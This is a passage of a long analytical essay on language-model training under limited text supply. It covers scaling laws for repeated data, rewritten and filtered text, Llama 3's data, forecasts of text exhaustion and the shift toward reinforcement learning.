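The 2023 formula allows for diminishing gains from extra passes over the data but not for harm, a flaw its creators acknowledged. They left out most of the runs in which loss went back up, reasoning that a developer could stop training earlier.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over the data. Their formula counts repeated tokens as if they were new, then adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. Even with one fitted constant for the penalty, it matched the losses much better than the 2023 formula did, including on the 2023 runs.

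Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond a certain compute budget, a bigger model trained with fewer passes over the data does better. This reverses part of the 2023 advice from Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended spending extra compute mainly on more passes. They thought Galactica should have had 40 billion parameters instead of 120 billion, and made nearly 13 passes instead of 4.25. Lovelace and colleagues tested their finding by training the best model according to each group's scaling law, given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The model based on the 2023 law had 950 million parameters and made seven passes, reaching a perplexity of 19.3. The model based on their own law had 2.2 billion parameters and made three passes, reaching 17.7 (lower is better).

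The rule of about four passes has held up better, though the number depends on how many training tokens there are per parameter. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) directly compared runs on repeated text with measured runs on fresh text, for models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. At up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four to five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, that took about ten passes.

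The best number of passes falls as models grow if the amount of text is fixed, but not if the text grows with the model. Chai and Xiong trained eight models on the same billion unique tokens. The one with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and the one with 2 billion after fewer than four. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near four. They found that the harm from repetition depends mainly on the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. That explains why the 2022 and 2023 results seemed to conflict, since this ratio is small for four passes over a well-sized collection and huge for a hundred passes over a tiny one.

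The order of repetition also matters. Repeating each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large increase. Repeating computer code also did more harm than repeating prose.

Better training settings can reduce the damage from repeating text. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. Lovelace and colleagues cut their penalty by about 70 per cent by making weight decay ten times stronger than usual. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) used only 100 million unique tokens. With the earlier recipe, loss reached a minimum of 3.35 nats at 10^19 FLOP, then rose as they added compute. When they tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each scale and averaged the predictions of several separately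 trained models, loss kept falling, to below 3.20 nats at 10^20 FLOP. Averaging makes the result more computationally demanding to use, because every model in the group has to run.

Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, gives a formula for Nardo's case, in which text has a price instead of a fixed limit. When text is free, the formula gives the same division of computing between model size and text as DeepMind's. As text gets more expensive, it becomes best to train on a smaller collection more times.

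### Rewriting the text

A laboratory can also have a model rewrite each document so that the next training pass presents the same content in different words. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rewritten web pages made training about three times faster, and a 2025 study that reported a speed-up of five to ten times when about 30 per cent of the text was rewritten. Those figures measure how quickly a model reaches a given quality, not how much it can eventually learn from a fixed collection of text.

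Yu and Xiong (2026) tested that more directly in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters about a tenth of the text that DeepMind's rule recommends. A small language model rephrased the documents or turned them into exercises, such as questions with answers. Yu and Xiong trained this rewriter to write well, stay faithful to the source and produce text that the model being trained had not yet learned.

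The 2-billion-parameter model had 4 billion unique tokens to train on. Plain repetition stopped helping after 52 billion training tokens, and the resulting model was as good as one trained on 22 billion fresh tokens. With rewriting, the model kept improving up to 70 billion training tokens and matched one trained on 74 billion fresh tokens. The model trained with rewriting averaged 58.6 per cent on nine tests, against 54.5 for repetition and 57.8 for a model trained on 70 billion different tokens.

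It is surprising that rewritten text beat new text, and I suspect the tests overstate its advantage. Yu and Xiong steered the rewriter with FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks, and much of its output was in question-and-answer form, like many of the tests. The rewritten text helped most on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, where the model scored 47.3 per cent against 41.7 with new text. On HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending of a scene, it scored lower, 53.9 against 56.5. The rewriter had also learned from text outside the 4 billion tokens, so some outside knowledge may have entered the rewritten text, although Yu and Xiong took care to prevent this.

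Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters and compared repeating documents with using up to 16 paraphrases of each, written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrasing worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for those above about 190 million. Their fitted law implies that paraphrasing does almost nothing for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

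The two results conflict less than they appear to. Yu and Xiong's models had only two unique tokens per parameter, and Qin and colleagues also found paraphrasing most useful when data was scarce. The rewriters differed too. When Yu and Xiong used an untrained rewriter with the same instructions, the advantage over repetition fell from 5.2 times as many effective tokens to 2.1 times. Neither comparison counts the computation used for rewriting toward the training budget.

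The standard objection to machine-written text is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output, generation after generation, lose the rare words, facts and styles found in human writing. Yu and Xiong saw how this could start. Their untrained rewriter gave wrong or unsupported answers in 57 per cent of its exercises, and its text was more predictable than the originals. After training, 96 per cent of its exercises were faithful, and its text was nearly as varied as the originals. But every rewrite started from a human document, so the experiment doesn't cover a web that gradually fills with model output, where developers can't tell which documents people wrote.

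### Better text instead of more

Taylor and colleagues concluded from Galactica that developers might be overvaluing quantity compared with filtering. Muennighoff and colleagues tested two filters on 178 billion tokens of web text. One kept the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict most easily. Training on the remaining 44 billion tokens nearly twice improved results on the language tests. The other filter removed documents with overlapping passages, and training on the remaining 21 billion tokens four times did not help. Discarding three quarters of the text can therefore produce a better model, at least when the text is noisy and the compute would otherwise be used on poor pages.

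Filtering text and repeating what remains offers less to a laboratory that has already filtered. nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens came largely from selected collections, and a second filter would shrink them further. Yu and Xiong tried a version of this by letting a model repeat its whole collection until it stopped improving, then repeating only the best-rated documents. Their 1.1-billion-parameter model scored an average of 51.5 per cent, slightly below the 51.7 per cent it scored with plain repetition.

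Computer code can replace some prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to half of the training tokens could be Python with no loss on language tests. They suggested adding enough code to double a collection and then making four passes over it, which would give eight times the tokens. That works for a language with little text, but the world's code was only about a trillion tokens by nostalgebraist's generous estimate, so it could not double a collection of 3.2 trillion.

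### From small models to large ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from models hundreds of times smaller than the one a hundredfold run would train, and the formulas disagree more as models grow. Muennighoff and colleagues use the same value, 15.4, for every model size, while in Qin and colleagues' law the most that repeats can add falls as the model gets bigger.

The 8.7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is much larger than any that Qin and colleagues trained, so it provides a rough check on both laws. By the 2023 loss formula, a loss 0.5 per cent higher corresponds to about 150 billion fresh tokens instead of 178 billion. The table compares this with each law's prediction for that model, then gives both laws' predictions for the 510-billion-parameter model needed for a hundredfold run. All figures are effective tokens after four passes.

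| Source of the estimate | 8.7 billion parameters, 44 billion unique tokens | 510 billion parameters, 3.2 trillion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | 164 billion | 11.9 trillion |
| Measured loss | about 150 billion | no measurement |
| Qin and colleagues' formula | about 120 billion | about 4.5 trillion |

The measurement falls between the two laws, so the 2023 formula seems to overestimate the value of repeated text somewhat, and the 2026 one to underestimate it. They differ by a factor of more than 2.5 at 510 billion parameters, which is 850 times the size of the largest model in Qin and colleagues' study. Chai and Xiong also dispute part of Qin and colleagues' law. In their measurements, repeats keep more of their value when each parameter has more tokens, whereas Qin and colleagues found the opposite. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to Qin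 and colleagues inferring the value of repeats from a fitted formula, which magnifies small errors.

The disagreement matters less for the hundredfold run than it appears to from the table. If repeats are nearly worthless at that size, the developer can train a bigger model on one pass through the text, and the predicted result falls only from 84 times GPT-3's compute to 67 times.

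## Llama 3 and the models of 2025 and 2026: whether the shortage of text arrived

None of the repetition experiments used a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so they could not show whether a laboratory would find enough text for a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run of that size, which Meta carried out that year. Meta trained its flagship model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 121 times GPT-3's compute, on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

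Meta may not have been the first to do a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-3's. In the 2024 revision of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at around 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither company published how much text it used, but DeepMind's rule implies about 13 trillion tokens for each model. If the compute estimate is right, GPT-4 was the first model trained at that scale, and it came out in March 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3. Jones had expected such projects to start within months.

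For Llama 3's compute, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 11 trillion training tokens, and Meta used nearly 40 per cent more. It had fitted its own scaling law with the equal-compute method, on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, which gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The token figure is hard to reproduce, because the constants Meta printed, D = 0.29 × C^0.53, give only about 10 trillion tokens for Llama 3's compute, and rounding explains just part of the difference. Meta noticed that the loss curves get flatter around their minimum as budgets grow, and concluded that a moderate error in the balance between parameters and tokens would do little harm. Czech and colleagues' estimate that Llama 3 wasted little compute supports that.

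Llama 3 used nearly five times nostalgebraist's figure of 3.2 trillion tokens. Google had probably passed that figure by May 2023 with PaLM 2, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated used roughly 4 trillion. Llama 3 also used more than the 9 trillion words, or about 13 trillion tokens, that Epoch AI had estimated in 2022 as the world's stock of high-quality text. Forecasters in 2022 expected demand to exceed that stock in early or mid-2024, and Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024. They correctly predicted how fast developers would use text but underestimated how much there was.

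The extra text does not seem to have been of poor quality. Llama 3 405B scored 87.3 per cent on MMLU, against 69.3 for PaLM and 67.6 for Chinchilla. Some of that gain came from more compute and from training after the main run, and some may have come from test questions leaking onto the web, but if the extra text had been junk, the model would hardly have matched GPT-4.

### Why the 2022 counts were low

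nostalgebraist could not tell whether the laboratories' filters had already kept most of the good web pages. They had not. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens of plain text. DeepMind's 506 billion tokens of selected pages amount to 0.4 per cent of that.

Epoch AI's own 2022 figure was wrong for another reason. Epoch AI assumed that developers would keep mixing in web pages in about the same proportion as before, which was reasonable while people thought of web pages as filler. But in 2023 Penedo and colleagues built a 5-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl alone, and models trained on it did better than models trained on curated sources. Another study that year got its best results by keeping only about a tenth of a Common Crawl sample. Villalobos and colleagues judged from such results that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent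 of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of quality. For Common Crawl that means 13 to 52 trillion tokens, which is enough to train Llama 3 except at the lowest part of the range.

To filter its web data, Meta extracted the text from raw pages and removed duplicate addresses, near-identical documents, and any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. To judge quality, it described its requirements to the chat version of Llama 2, had that model rate documents, and trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the ratings so that it could rate the whole archive with less computation. Similar classifiers picked out pages containing mathematics or code. About 17 per cent of the final mix was code, or roughly 2.7 trillion tokens, whereas nostalgebraist's generous estimate for all the world's code had been one trillion. Meta's figure probably includes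 ordinary web pages with code in them, and perhaps some repeats.

With these methods, Meta's collection grew from 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to about 15 trillion for Llama 3 in roughly a year. The supply of web text hardly changed in that time.

### How much public text there is

For the new forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the web directly, instead of scaling up from books and papers as before. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, and an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, at about four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they got a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

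They then adjusted for filtering, which leaves between a tenth and two fifths of the raw text, and for training on the same text several times, which multiplies the effective stock by up to five. The result is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. By DeepMind's rule, a training run that used them all would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 150,000 times GPT-3's compute.

The largest collections of text had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that trend continued, and allowing for limits on compute, the largest training runs would use up the available text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

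Much of that margin depends on training on the same text more than once. If a fifth of the indexed web is usable, it holds about 100 trillion good tokens, not counting repeats. If the number of tokens in the largest training run grew 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's, it would reach that total by autumn 2026. Counting repeats as new text would delay that point by about a year and a half, but the 2026 experiments gave conflicting results on how much very large models gain from repeated text.

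Private text would not help for long either. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Adding both to the public web would delay the point at which text runs out by only a year and a half, even if companies could lawfully pool them, which is unlikely. Paying people to write would add far less text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

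So far the trend in text has roughly continued. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training text, lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. Extending the trend from Llama 3 gives about 30 trillion for that date. The Qwen3 figure counts tokens seen in training, so it may include repeats and machine-written text.

### Small models trained far past the best division

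Alibaba trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, as well as its biggest model, on all 36 trillion tokens. The table compares several recent models with Chinchilla. The token counts for the small models come from *UberWeb*.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 121 |
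| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 2.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 1.2 |

Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took more compute to train. DeepMind's rule considers only training compute, and by that measure Qwen3-1.7B is far too small for the compute used to train it. But generating each token also takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model can save compute overall if it is used heavily.

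By the corrected loss formula, the model that would match Llama 3 8B's predicted loss with the least training compute has 34 billion parameters and 650 billion training tokens. Training it would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Meta used 5.5 times as much for Llama 3 8B. But the larger model needs 52 billion more operations for every token it generates, so the smaller model makes up for its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens. According to figures that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, and at that rate it would take about three months to reach that total. This is only a rough guide, because the formula is applied far outside the runs it was fitted to. Even so, for a company with many users, the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor before the smaller model used more compute overall.

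Training small models on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio hardly brings the shortage of text closer, because the same collection serves every model in a family. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on text that Meta had gathered for the 405-billion-parameter model anyway. Demand for new text rises only when developers train their largest model past that ratio. For a fixed compute budget, training on five times the usual tokens per parameter takes about 2.2 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if developers trained their largest models this way, text would run out about a year earlier.

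### Whether PaLM was the peak

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the essayist Gwern predicted that, because of DeepMind's result, PaLM would be the "high-water mark" for the parameter count of dense models, which use every parameter for every token. He also expected developers to fully train models of PaLM's size, perhaps by continuing to train the existing ones.

He was right about published models. Llama 3 405B has a quarter fewer parameters than PaLM's 540 billion, and nobody appears to have published a larger dense model since PaLM. The prediction can't be checked for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they keep the sizes of their models secret.

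DeepMind's result sets no upper limit on model size, because the best size still grows with the square root of compute. For Llama 3's budget, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 563 billion parameters, and an appendix table by Hoffmann and colleagues lists 520 billion for a budget 10 per cent larger. If Meta had followed the rule in 2024, Llama 3 would have been larger than PaLM. It was smaller because Meta's own scaling law favoured more text and a smaller model.

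Gwern was also right that sparse (mixture-of-experts) models would become useful, since they let a developer add parameters without a proportional increase in arithmetic. In later notes on the post, he says that the best ones of 2025 scarcely resemble those of 2021. He was half right about finishing the training of older models. Llama 3 is close to a fully trained PaLM, but Meta built it from scratch, and no laboratory is known to have resumed training PaLM. He also worried that few people would get to try such a model, but Meta let anyone download Llama 3.

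### The turn to reinforcement learning

Next-token training on a huge collection of text is now called pretraining, because more training follows it. Since late 2024 the most important later stage has been reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or code that must pass tests. The program scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful ones more probable. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, write out long stretches of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

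The method needs checkable problems instead of new text, and it moves compute from training to use. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of working before a 100-token answer does about fifty times as much arithmetic as one that answers directly. This makes it more attractive to train small models on far more text than under the best division of compute between model size and training text.

Laboratories say little about how they divide their compute, so the clearest public evidence for the shift comes from their models' results. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan had led the 2020 scaling-law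 paper at OpenAI. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The ability score is Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that puts results from many tests on one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on OpenAI's own code | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
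| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet their ability scores differ by 22 points. The difference must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, with identical pretraining losses and scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

These gains sped up progress as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had counted the world's text in 2022, wrote in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, by about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement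 learning and that Anthropic adopted it later. Others attribute Anthropic's jump to AI agents that help write its code.

### Whether a shortage of text caused the turn

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it that year, told the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute kept growing but there is only one internet. He said the field had reached "peak data" and named agents, machine-written text and more computation when a model is used as possible ways forward. His account fits the order of events, in which the flagship models of 2023 and early 2024 used up the easily available text and laboratories then turned to other methods.

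The reception of GPT-4.5 seemed to support his view. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as a much bigger model without the reasoning training, and many users found it disappointing for its price. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) rated models on a single scale of ability fitted to 38 tests. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, against 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.28 for o1 and 2.51 for o3.

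GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, by more than half of a typical year's progress at the frontier. It looked weak because o1 had improved on GPT-4o by more, using the same base model and reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had only begun to exploit. Any company with more chips would have put them into reinforcement learning at that point, whether or not it was short of text. GPT-4.5's lower loss doesn't show whether OpenAI was short of text either, since a bigger model predicts better even when trained on the same text.

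OpenAI's loss figures offer a better test. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that, apart from GPT-4.5, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which could be a sign of a shortage. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The world's stock of human text did not suddenly grow in February 2026, so if a shortage had held pretraining back, laboratories got around it without new text from people. If they did so with better methods or machine-written text, the shortage was a much weaker limit than the 2022 forecasts implied.

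OpenAI measured the loss on only a small sample of its own computer code, so a better mixture of code in the training text could lower it without improving the prediction of prose. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Anthropic measured its models on different data and got a gentler curve. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225. The loss therefore fell by 0.025 in about seven months, after falling by 0.029 in the previous 22. Sebastian Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) takes OpenAI's curve as confirmation that pretraining never stalled and had only become boring next to reinforcement learning. Raschka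 would still like to see the loss plotted against compute. Without that plot, nobody outside the laboratories can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less, 机器之心 reports. A compute-optimal dense model trained with 10^26 FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Llama 3 used in 2024. Sparse models may need more text for each active parameter. Vladimir Nesov, a forecaster who comments on LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's use about 60 tokens per active parameter, which gives 32 trillion tokens. That would still fit within the usable part of Common Crawl if the usable share is towards the upper end of the 10 to 40 per cent range. These models did not need a new supply of text because Anthropic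 had not made training runs large enough to require one.

The evidence suggests that the turn to reinforcement learning happened mainly because it offered more improvement for the same compute, and that text scarcity was a lesser cause. Good text did become harder to find after 2023, which probably made bigger pretraining runs a little less attractive. Nobody has yet tested the forecast for 2028, since it concerns runs hundreds of times larger than those Anthropic describes.

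### Sixfold a year

Kaplan explains the small runs by saying that better algorithms account for most of the growth in what models can do. Ho and colleagues had tried to measure the contribution of algorithms a year earlier. They assumed that ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and estimated the slope from three generations of Meta's models, each with several sizes trained by the same recipe. They credited algorithms with any improvement that compute did not explain, and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year.

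That estimate is very uncertain. The first two generations of Meta's models give gains of fivefold and fourfold, the third gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. By the central estimate, algorithms account for just over half of the yearly improvement at the frontier and extra compute for the rest, so "dominated" is somewhat too strong for these data up to 2025. Kaplan's data extend a year later and come from inside a laboratory.

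At sixfold a year, less than five months of progress matches the twofold reduction in compute that DeepMind could have achieved on Gopher by dividing compute better between model size and training text. That reduction was available only once, while these gains have continued. If the rate held, two years would cut the compute for a model as able as Llama 3 405B from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24, less than half of what Google used to train PaLM. The two measures are not quite alike, because DeepMind's reduction is in the compute needed to reach the same loss, while the sixfold figure is based on test scores and so includes gains from reinforcement learning.

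Compute remained important to the laboratories even as training runs became more efficient. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, machine-written text and reinforcement learning all require it. By his account, much of Anthropic's compute goes into finding out how to train the next model with less compute, whereas Jones had imagined that rich companies would put their money into single giant runs.

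This makes it harder to anticipate strong models by counting chips. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for their strictest duties, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user worried that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters would fail, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train strong models. Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 had needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that with methods discovered since then, an equally strong model would need about 10^26.
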